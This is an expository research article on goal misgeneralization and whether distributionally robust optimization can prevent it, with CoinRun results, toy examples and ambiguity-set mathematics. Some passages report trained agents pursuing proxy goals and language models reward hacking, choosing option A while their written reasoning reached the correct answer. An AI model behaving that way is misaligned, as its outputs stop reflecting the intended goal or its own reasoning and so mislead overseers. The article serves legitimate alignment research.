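# Distributionally robust training as a defense against goal misgeneralization

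## Learned goals that fail outside training, and the proposal to train for the worst case

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system keeps its abilities in new situations but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the one its designers intended. It can arise when a proxy goal rewards nearly the same behavior as the intended goal throughout training. Good training results then do not show which goal the system will follow when the two call for different behavior. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods, with roots in 1950s operations research, that fits a model to the worst probability distribution in a chosen set instead of to the training distribution alone. Some researchers have proposed DRO, or close relatives of it, as a defense. They reason that if training concentrates on the situations a system currently handles worst, the situations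 that expose a proxy goal should not stay rare.

Here, "goal" describes behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when an observer can view its behavior as performing some task well. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it.

### The CoinRun experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first empirical demonstrations of the failure, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers altered the game so that in training the coin was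 always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random accessible spot.

The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, and it generally ran past the coin. The coin had some influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see coins would have. But "move right" described the behavior much better than "get the coin". A further test supported "move right" over "go to the wall". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving through it in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall.

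The team then varied how often the coin was placed at random during training. Random placement in just 2% of levels sharply reduced misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. The levels had varied in layout and hazards from the start, but the agent evidently also needed distinguishing cases, meaning situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behavior.

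The number of such cases needed seems to depend on the task. In a maze game from the same work, the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the researchers gradually enlarged the region in which it could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The 2% result from CoinRun is therefore hopeful, but not a general threshold.

### Which goals agents learn

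Langosco and colleagues expected agents to settle on proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rest on simpler features or lead to reward more often. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined this in more detail by training 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, some with one target and some with two in succession. Each agent was then placed in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, to see which it reached first. A single score per object, fitted to part of an agent's choices, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

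Shape tended to drive these choices more than color. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one test, where an agent that had learned to seek a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so a general rule about which feature agents prefer looks unlikely. Agents were still drawn to features of the first target after training on the second, and a feature that both targets shared hindered the learning of new ones. The order of the two stages affected the results, though Brown and Young's predictive model did nearly as well when it ignored order. Their evidence comes from one architecture in one kind of maze, with a single training run per sequence of targets.

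Language models can fail in a way that closely resembles the coin example. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct. On test questions with shuffled options, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is roughly chance. The same model trained on shuffled options got 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this failure, but size alone does not explain the difference, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to 31%.

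Several of these models still reached the right number in their written reasoning but gave A as their final answer anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this happened on 19% of test items according to a mechanical check of the numbers and on 66% according to another language model. Even the lower figure is hard to explain as lost ability. A further 200 training steps with shuffled options restored some models but left others partly biased, most visibly on questions from unrelated subjects. Examples that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal may therefore fail to remove the proxy if they are introduced after earlier training has established it.

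### Lost ability, a wrong reward and a wrong goal

A system that does badly in a new situation may be unable to perform the task there, may have learned what a faulty reward taught it, or may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah and colleagues illustrate the differences with an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, the agent gets stuck because it can no longer navigate. When they replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skillfully and collects one penalty after another. The training reward favored only the correct order, so the agent had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for staying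 near the other bot, the same behavior would have scored well, and the fault would have been in the reward.

The system's score in the new situation gives a rough way to tell a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralization. If the reward is misspecified, the system scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas under goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues point out, it scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses the coin example to illustrate goal misgeneralization, and illustrates a misspecified reward with an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators without making their answers correct more often.

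Researchers agree more on the distinction between goal misgeneralization and goal misspecification than on the terms for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "underspecified" only for goal misgeneralization and calls the other fault an incorrect specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists underspecification as a frequent cause of a misspecified goal, and adds that both faults can occur in one system. Real cases can also be hard to classify. For example, InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback, gives informative answers to harmful requests, which Shah and colleagues count as goal misgeneralization. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that classification holds only if the people supplying the feedback would have preferred a refusal. Such counterfactual questions will get harder to answer as systems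 and their training data grow.

Formal definitions also have gaps. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and its behavior there is better explained as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of a fixed, unoptimized rule. This definition sorted the cases correctly in a small gridworld, but the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise its failure is one of ability.

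The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model reduces failures of ability, but if the agent has learned a biased representation of what is rewarding, the improvement also makes it pursue the wrong goal more competently. DRO changes how much each situation counts in training but leaves the reward as the designers wrote it, so it does not correct a misspecified reward.

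### Ten doors

An example much smaller than CoinRun allows exact calculation. An agent sees which of ten doors hides a coin and opens one door. The intended goal is "open the coin's door" and the proxy goal is "open door 10". The loss is 1 for opening a wrong door and 0 for opening the right one. In training, the coin is behind door 10 except in a share *a* of cases, which are split evenly among doors 1 to 9. In deployment, the coin is equally likely to be behind any door.

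The proxy fails exactly when the coin is elsewhere than behind door 10. Its expected loss is therefore *a* in training and 9/10 in deployment, while the intended rule has zero loss in both. For *a* = 0.02:

| | Coin behind door 10 | Coin behind each of doors 1 to 9 | Expected loss of the proxy | Expected loss of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 98% | about 0.22% | 2% | 0 |
| Deployment | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 |

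About 200 of 10,000 training cases distinguish the two goals, or about 22 for each of the nine doors. A developer who sees 98% success in training could easily attribute the remaining failures to noise.

The ten-door example illustrates only the arithmetic of rare distinguishing cases. It involves a single action, so there is little difference between a goal and a habit, whereas the CoinRun agent needed real skill to reach the wrong place.

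### Average-case training

Most machine learning minimizes expected loss, or maximizes expected reward, on the training distribution. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of a model, $Z$ for a training case, $\ell(\theta, Z)$ for the loss on that case and $P$ for the training distribution. Average-case training then looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta,Z)\big].$$

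In supervised learning, where each training input comes with its correct answer, the practical version replaces $P$ with the average over the collected examples and is called empirical risk minimization.

If *a* is zero, this objective cannot separate the two goals in the ten-door example, since both have zero loss. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. If *a* is 0.02, the intended rule is strictly better and a perfect optimizer would find it, but real training is imperfect and may still settle on the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training may return any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the cases that distinguish the two goals make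 up a share of training no larger than $\varepsilon$, then at least one policy that training may return pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and does badly by the intended one. In the ten-door example, a tolerance of two percentage points is enough to allow this.

The theorem establishes that the failure is possible, and says nothing about how likely it is. In CoinRun, after all, agents that saw 2% of randomized levels mostly learned to get the coin. Which acceptable policy training delivers depends on the leanings of the network and the algorithm, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple model of how those leanings act. They treat a system as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$ and let reinforcement learning adjust only the weights. Policies with less than the highest training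 reward die out. Between two policies $i$ and $j$ that share the highest reward $r^*$, the logarithm of the ratio $w_i/w_j$ changes at the rate

$$(w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. As long as some worse policy keeps $\bar r$ below $r^*$, the policy that started out likelier pulls further ahead, whatever it does outside training.

Suppose the mixture in the ten-door example contains only the intended rule, with weight $w$, and the proxy, with weight $1-w$. Under the same dynamics, the log-odds of the intended rule rise at the rate $2a\,w(1-w)$, so $w$ eventually approaches 1 for any positive *a*. At *a* = 0.02, however, the log-odds rise fifty times more slowly than they would if every training case distinguished the two goals, and more slowly still if the proxy starts with most of the weight.

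Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model to fit their description. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters, "Alice", who answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob", who does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A-questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B-questions from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were identical. Because the researchers planted the two characters, the result does not indicate how often such splits arise naturally, but it does show how training can select a policy for its reward on some inputs and so destroy performance on others, even when the model is still able to handle them.

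### From the average case to the worst case

DRO keeps the loss function and changes the distribution. In place of $P$ it uses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions against which the designer wants protection, and looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,Z)\big].$$

For each candidate model, the inner maximization (often called the adversary) finds the distribution in the set on which that model has the highest expected loss. That loss is the model's worst-case loss, and the outer minimization searches for the model whose worst-case loss is lowest. The worst distribution may change as the model changes, so an algorithm typically has to keep updating both.

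*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. It places the approach between average-case training and robust optimization. The approach reduces to average-case training when its set of distributions contains only the training distribution $P$. Robust optimization drops probabilities and optimizes for the single worst case, which can make its solutions too cautious for practical use. Between these extremes, the solution depends on the choice of set, such as a ball around $P$ or a list of known subpopulations.

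For the ten doors, the smallest useful set of distributions contains the training distribution and the deployment distribution. Over this set, the proxy has a worst-case loss of 0.9 and the intended rule has a worst-case loss of 0. A training process that comes within two percentage points of the lowest possible worst-case loss can therefore no longer return the proxy, and neither can one that comes within fifty.

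Surveys of AI safety already list DRO as a remedy. *AI Alignment* (2023) treats goal misgeneralization as one of two main challenges that distribution shift raises for alignment. It includes DRO among the training methods that might help, on the grounds that a model that does well across several distributions is less likely to rely on features that happened to predict success in one. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) treats DRO similarly. Neither survey derives the defense step by step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest. Their objective replaces loss with regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a situation and the best achievable there. In their gridworld experiments, regret-based training resisted proxy goals better than average-case training did.

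### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for worst-case training as a defense against goal misgeneralization rests on five premises.

1. The ambiguity set covers deployment: the distribution of situations that the system will meet in use belongs to the set.
2. The feedback on shifted cases is right: wherever the adversary moves probability, the loss still measures success at the intended goal.
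3. Pursuing the wrong goal costs enough there: under the deployment distribution, a system that follows the proxy has a clearly higher expected loss than worst-case training would tolerate.
4. Training finds a near-worst-case solution: the worst-case loss of the finished model lies within some small $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable.
5. The resulting system is still useful: protection against unlikely conditions does not cost so much performance in likely ones that developers would decline to use it.

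The first four combine in one line. Let $D$ be the deployment distribution and $\hat\theta$ the trained model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell(\hat\theta,Z)\big]\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\hat\theta,Z)\big]\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta,Z)\big]+\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality holds because $D$ is in the set, and the second because training came close to the optimum. If following the proxy in deployment would produce a loss greater than the right-hand side, the trained model cannot be following it there. If the loss is also correct, a low value means the model is doing what the designers wanted. The argument is attractive largely because it doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy in advance. A developer who already knew of the proxy could instead collect counterexamples to it.

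For the ten doors, all five premises hold almost by construction. The example places the deployment distribution in the set, the loss is correct behind every door, the proxy incurs a loss of 0.9, and the intended rule does well elsewhere without doing worse in training. Outside such examples, the premises are substantial assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two of them explicitly for their own method: that designers can train in distinguishing situations once they have found them, and that the reward there reliably favors the intended goal. They concede that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. The first and fifth premises are also in tension, because a larger set is more likely to contain the deployment distribution but may raise, and cannot lower, the smallest worst-case loss any model can achieve.

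## What counts as a nearby distribution

The defense works only if the ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution, which depends on how the designer builds the set. DRO researchers mostly use four constructions. A designer can fix a few averages of the data, change how often the training cases occur, let cases turn into other cases with a penalty for each change, or mix the distributions of known groups. In the ten-door example, the same deployment distribution is a moderate distance from training under one construction and unreachable under another.

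Below, $P$ and $D$ are again the training and deployment distributions, and $Q$ is any candidate for membership in the set.

### Moment sets

Scarf's inventory study, RAND's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, protected the buyer with a moment set, which contains all distributions whose chosen averages (moments) fall in a permitted region. For a list of functions $f$ and a region $F$, the set is

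$$\mathcal{U}=\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(Z)]\in F\}.$$

Scarf's set, which fixes the mean and variance of demand, corresponds to $f(Z)=(Z,Z^2)$, with a single permitted value for each average.

Moment sets leave out most of the information in a large data set. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always includes implausible ones. In Scarf's problem, the worst distribution concentrates all demand on two values. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) cite a finding that the resulting order quantity performs poorly under more likely patterns of demand.

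For the ten doors with *a* = 0.02, the average door number is 9.9 in training and 5.5 in deployment, so a set that fixes the average at 9.9 excludes the deployment distribution. The set still contains a distribution with the coin behind door 9 in 10% of cases, which raises the proxy's loss to five times its training value. If *a* is zero, the average is 10, and the set contains only the training distribution because no other distribution has that average.

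### Divergence balls

Researchers later turned to sets that contain every distribution within some discrepancy of a reference distribution, usually the collected sample. The designer can then tune the size of the set. One family of discrepancies, the φ-divergences, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each case. With finitely many cases,

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

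where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. A ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $D_\phi(Q,P)\le r$. Two common choices are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Pearson's chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},\qquad \chi^2(Q,P)=\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Both divergences are infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to a case that never occurs under $P$. Distributions in a ball built from either divergence can therefore change how often training cases occur, but cannot add new cases.

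This is decisive for the ten doors with *a* = 0. The deployment distribution is infinitely far from training, and no KL or chi-squared ball contains a displaced coin, however large its radius. Worst-case training over such a ball is the same as training on door 10 alone. With *a* = 0.02 the distances become finite. The chi-squared divergence of deployment from training is

$$\chi^2(D,P)=\frac{0.81}{a}+\frac{0.01}{1-a}-1\approx 39.5,$$

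and the KL divergence is $0.9\log 45+0.1\log(0.1/0.98)$, or about 3.2 nats.

Some divergences stay finite even when new cases appear. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is 0.9 for the ten doors with *a* = 0. The KL divergence with its two arguments exchanged is $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats. But according to Kuhn and colleagues, the DRO literature often restricts sets defined by these divergences, too, to reweightings of the reference distribution. "Divergence ball" here means a set with that restriction.

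Dropping the restriction causes a different problem. Gao and Kleywegt observe that a ball based on the reversed KL divergence (Burg entropy) lets some probability move to any set of cases, in an amount that depends on the radius and not on how extreme those cases are. An unrestricted total variation ball of radius 0.1 would likewise let a tenth of the coins move behind door 9, behind door 1, or to somewhere no agent could reach, and would count all three shifts as the same size.

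The support problem is worse with real data sets, because a designer has only a sample from the training distribution. With *a* = 0.02, a sample of 100 cases would contain about two displaced coins. At least seven of the other nine doors would then never hide the coin in the sample, and deployment would be infinitely far from the sample in KL divergence even though it is only 3.2 nats from the underlying training distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) show in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that, for continuous data, a KL ball around a finite sample contains the true distribution with probability zero. Every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the sampled points, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution.

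### Transport distance

Transport distance measures the effort of turning one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other: it specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and it has to use up the first pile and leave exactly the second. Formally, a coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ alone follows $P$ and $z'$ alone follows $Q$. If $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings, the transport distance is

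$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

The function $c$ is the ground cost, which assigns a number to changing case $z$ into case $z'$. This number is never negative, and it is zero when the case is unchanged. With finitely many cases, finding the plan with the lowest total ground cost is a linear program. A transport ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $W_c(P,Q)\le r$, even if some of $Q$'s cases never occurred in training.

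In the ten-door example, we can measure how far a coin moves by the number of doors it travels. With *a* = 0, the only plan is to leave a tenth of the coins behind door 10 and move a tenth to each of the other doors, for an average distance of (0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 4.5 doors. With *a* = 0.02, doors 1 to 9 each already have about 0.22% of the coins and need only another 9.78 percentage points, which lowers the average distance to 4.4 doors.

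| Distance of deployment from training | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.002 | *a* = 0.02 | *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport distance (doors) | 4.5 | 4.49 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Chi-squared divergence | infinite | 404 | 39.5 | 3.1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | infinite | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Total variation, unrestricted | 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

The rows have different units, so values can only be compared within a row. If displaced coins fall from 2% of training to 0.2%, the chi-squared divergence grows about tenfold while the transport distance barely changes. A divergence ball is thus most sensitive to the rarity of distinguishing cases, which is what makes goal misgeneralization likely.

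Divergences and transport distances can also rank distributions in opposite orders. If *a* = 0.02 and the coin in deployment is always behind door 9, the KL divergence from training is 6.1 nats, nearly twice that of the uniform distribution, but the transport distance is only about 1.1 doors, a quarter of the uniform distribution's. A coin that is always behind door 1 gives the same 6.1 nats but a transport distance of 8.9 doors, because the KL divergence doesn't take into account that door 9 is next to door 10.

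Gao and Kleywegt give an example of the same reversal with photographs. They summarize an image by its histogram of gray levels and suppose that a poor camera has recorded it with too little contrast. In KL divergence, the true histogram is 5.05 from the recorded one, while the histogram of a nearly black, useless image is only 2.33 away. Any KL ball large enough to contain the true histogram therefore also contains the useless one. In transport distance, which accounts for how close two gray levels are, the true histogram is 30.7 away and the useless one 84.0.

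For a long time, transport balls were hard to use because of the computation involved. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal studied them in 2007 for problems with finitely many cases. For continuous data, later methods relied on global optimization, which was slow and might miss the worst distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn removed much of this difficulty by centering the ball on the training sample and proving that, for many loss functions, finding the worst-case loss reduces to a finite convex program, in some cases a linear one. They also showed that, with a suitable radius, the ball contains the distribution that produced the sample with any chosen level of confidence. That guarantee covers sampling error but not a deployment distribution that differs from the one that produced the sample.

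### What the ground cost decides

The convex programs of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require losses with a special structure, which neural networks generally lack. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, handle networks with smooth losses by replacing the fixed radius with a fixed price $\lambda$ per unit of ground cost. For each training case $z$, the adversary then looks for the replacement $z'$ that maximizes

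$$\ell(\theta,z')-\lambda\,c(z,z').$$

This form shows that the ground cost determines which counterexamples the model is trained on and in what order, as well as which distributions belong to the set. Suppose the current model follows the proxy and the coin is behind door 10. Moving the coin to door 9 raises the loss from 0 to 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so the adversary gains from the move whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Moving it to door 1 raises the loss by the same amount but incurs a penalty of $9\lambda$, so when the adversary moves the coin, it always chooses door 9. Once the model has learned to open door 9 when the coin is there, the nearest remaining failure is at door 8, and the adversary will move the coin there only if $\lambda$ is below 1/2. It will move the coin to door 1 only if $\lambda$ is below 1/9.

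The cost doesn't have to be the number of doors along a wall. If the doors stood in a circle, no door would be more than five from door 10, and the distance of deployment from training at *a* = 0 would fall from 4.5 to 2.5. If every move had a cost of 1 regardless of length, the distance would be 0.9, the same as total variation. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation is a transport distance with this constant cost.

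A designer can also penalize long moves more heavily by raising the length of each move to a power $p$ and taking the $p$-th root of the average. For the ten doors, this gives a distance of 5.3 when $p$ is 2. As $p$ grows without limit, the distance approaches 9, the length of the longest move. A ball defined by this limit lets every case move up to a fixed distance and no farther, so it is closely related to training on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

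Transport balls can reach cases that divergence balls cannot, but only where the ground cost is finite. Sinha and colleagues use an infinite ground cost to stop the adversary from changing a case's label. They also suggest a ground cost that protects against changes in only a small region of an image and forbids changes elsewhere. If the coin's position lay outside that region, no transport ball would contain a displaced coin, just as no divergence ball would.

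Images show how difficult it can be to choose a cost. Suppose an agent sees a grayscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. In one altered version, a coin of 4 by 4 pixels, which differs from its background by 0.5, is in a new place. This affects 32 pixels and changes where the agent ought to go. In another version the whole picture is brighter by 0.1, which affects all 4,096 pixels and leaves the task as it was. Three ordinary ways of measuring the change give these costs:

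| Ground cost | Moving the coin | Brightening the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes over all pixels | 16 | about 410 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Largest change in any one pixel | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Brightening the level produces about 26 times as much total change as moving the coin. This helps the defense in one respect, because the cases that distinguish one goal from another lie close to the training data. But a budget large enough to cover ordinary differences in lighting also allows the adversary to erase the coin, draw several new ones or rearrange much of the level. And if the adversary moves the coin without updating the correct answer, it trains the agent to go where the coin used to be.

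Measuring distance by the largest change to any one pixel reverses the order, making the change in brightness nearer than moving the coin. A limit of 0.1 per pixel allows the change in brightness but excludes moving the coin. Training against changes within this limit could make an agent robust to lighting without ever showing it a case where the intended and proxy goals differ.

All three costs compare pixels, so none of them tracks what matters to the task. A designer could instead define the cost on a description of the scene, assigning zero cost to changes in lighting and a moderate cost to changes in the coin's position. This would work better, but it weakens one advantage of the defense, which is that nobody has to identify the proxy in advance. The designer would need to recognize that the coin's position might vary, though not to suspect the rule "move right".

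### Known groups and known features

If a designer can already divide the cases into groups, there is no need for a distance. Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the distributions of cases within $K$ groups. The mixture set contains every weighted combination of them:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kP_k:\ w_k\ge 0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1\Big\}.$$

The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary maximizes it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The worst-case loss is therefore that group's loss.

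For the ten doors, two groups are enough. One contains cases with the coin behind door 10, and the other contains cases with the coin spread evenly over the other nine doors. Weighting these groups 10% and 90% reproduces deployment exactly, whether displaced coins make up 2% of training or 0.002%. However, reweighting the groups can't change the proportions within them. A deployment in which the coin is always behind door 9 therefore lies outside this set, and covering it would take a separate group for each door. With *a* = 0, the training data also contain no displaced coins, so the designer would have to obtain them elsewhere to form the second group.

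A designer may know how often each feature occurs but not which features will occur together. The Fréchet set, one of the less common constructions that Kuhn and colleagues survey, fits this case because it fixes the distribution of each feature separately and leaves their joint distribution open. It is relevant to goal misgeneralization because proxy goals often come from features that coincide in training. Suppose half the training targets are red squares and half are blue circles. A Fréchet set built from the frequencies of colors and shapes includes a deployment with only red circles and blue squares, whereas a KL ball of any radius excludes it. But a Fréchet set can only recombine features that already vary. If the coin's position is a feature, fixing its distribution keeps the coin where it was in training.

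### Separate budgets for separate regions

A transport ball has a single budget, and the adversary may spend all of it in one part of the space of cases. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space into regions $A_1,\dots,A_m$ and give each its own budget $r_k$. A distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if some single coupling of $P$ and $Q$ satisfies

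$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{z\in A_k\}\,c(z,z')\big]\le r_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z\in A_k\}$ is 1 for cases that start in region $A_k$ and 0 for all others. The motivation comes from sampling error. If the true distribution is uniform and the sample is large, the cost of correcting the sample should be nearly even across regions, so a distribution that concentrates all the change in one region is an unlikely source of the data.

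Papagoudis and Boskos tested the idea on a simulated city with three regions, choosing sites for two fire stations from 100 samples of where incidents occur. They sized both kinds of set to contain the true distribution with 70% confidence, assuming it belonged to a known family. Over 100 trials, the local budgets gave a lower true cost than the single ball in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. The three budgets added up to 0.404, more than the ball's 0.319, so the advantage did not come from a smaller total. The method still lacks a theoretical guarantee for finite samples, and the simulation somewhat favors it because each station's cost depends on incidents in only part of the city.

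The assumption behind equal local budgets may be wrong for goal misgeneralization. At *a* = 0.02, almost all the coins start behind door 10, and changing the training distribution into the deployment distribution requires a budget of more than 4 there and almost none elsewhere. If each door were its own region and got a tenth of the 4.4 that a single ball needs, the set would exclude the deployment distribution. Local budgets can represent this shift if the designer gives nearly all of the budget to door 10, but doing so requires some prior idea of where deployment will differ from training.

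## What a worst-case guarantee promises

The worst-case loss is a maximum over the ambiguity set, so it bounds a model's expected loss in deployment from above whenever the set contains the deployment distribution. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that this holds for a set of any shape, because the argument requires only that the set contain the true distribution. The bound can be loose for the same reason.

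Zeng and Lam also compare the trained model with the best one available. Write $R(\theta)$ for a model's worst-case loss and $\theta^*$ for the model with the lowest expected loss in deployment. With $\hat\theta$ again standing for the trained model and $\varepsilon$ for the allowance for imperfect training, their argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(\hat\theta,Z)]-\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(\theta^*,Z)]\ \le\ R(\theta^*)-\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(\theta^*,Z)]+\varepsilon .$$

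This follows because the deployment loss of $\hat\theta$ is at most $R(\hat\theta)$, which is at most $R(\theta^*)+\varepsilon$. This bound depends on no model other than $\theta^*$, whereas the usual analysis of average-case training has to cover every model that training might return. For goal misgeneralization, this means that if even one model pursues the intended goal without loss everywhere in the set, as the intended rule does for the ten doors, the trained model's deployment loss is at most $\varepsilon$, however many proxies fit the training data.

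### From a loss to a rate of failure

To turn this into a statement about goals, suppose that losses are never negative and that each pursuit of the proxy goal, where it conflicts with the intended one, costs at least $C$. The expected loss is then at least $C$ times the rate of such pursuits, so

$$\Pr_D(\text{pursuit of the proxy})\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(\theta,Z)]}{C}\ \le\ \frac{R(\theta)}{C}.$$

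For the ten doors, $C$ is 1, and a model with a worst-case loss of 0.05 opens the wrong door in at most 5% of deployment cases. If a wrong door had a loss of only 0.1, the same worst-case loss would allow wrong doors in up to half of cases. Negative losses would break the bound, because they could offset the losses from pursuing the proxy in other cases.

The bound limits the average loss over deployment. If the coin is equally likely to be behind any door, a model can have a deployment loss of 0.1 and still fail every time the coin is behind door 1. The guarantee rules out such a model only if the set also contains distributions that put the coin behind door 1 much more often.

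The guarantee also covers only behavior on distributions in the set. A policy that opens the coin's door in rooms with ten doors and the last door in all other rooms has zero worst-case loss over any set of ten-door distributions, but it would ignore the coin in a room with eleven doors. More generally, two models with the same losses throughout the set get the same guarantee, even if one internally represents the intended goal and the other represents a goal that happens to require the same actions there.

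### Exchanging the radius for a price

A transport ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can find the worst one by checking them in turn. A duality theorem reduces the problem to a search over a single number. For a positive radius $r$,

$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(\theta,z')-\lambda\,c(Z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

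Here $\lambda$ is again the penalty per unit of ground cost. The expression inside the expectation is a training case's worst penalized loss, which is the highest value of loss minus penalty that the adversary can reach by moving that case.

The easy half of the theorem is that every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives a valid upper bound. If a plan produces a distribution in the ball from the training distribution at an average cost of at most $r$, the expected loss under that distribution equals the average penalized loss of the plan's moves plus $\lambda$ times their average cost. The first term is at most the expectation on the right-hand side, and the second is at most $\lambda r$.

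Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the best penalty rate gives a bound equal to the worst-case loss. They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the radius. This function never decreases, and it is concave because an equal mixture of distributions at radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ lies within the average of the two radii and has the average of the two losses. A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. Each penalty rate is the slope of one such line, and the average penalized loss is the line's height at radius zero, so the height of the lowest line at radius $r$ equals the worst-case loss. The proof does not require convexity, and it covers any ground cost and any reference distribution under a technical condition that lets the adversary choose its moves case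 by case.

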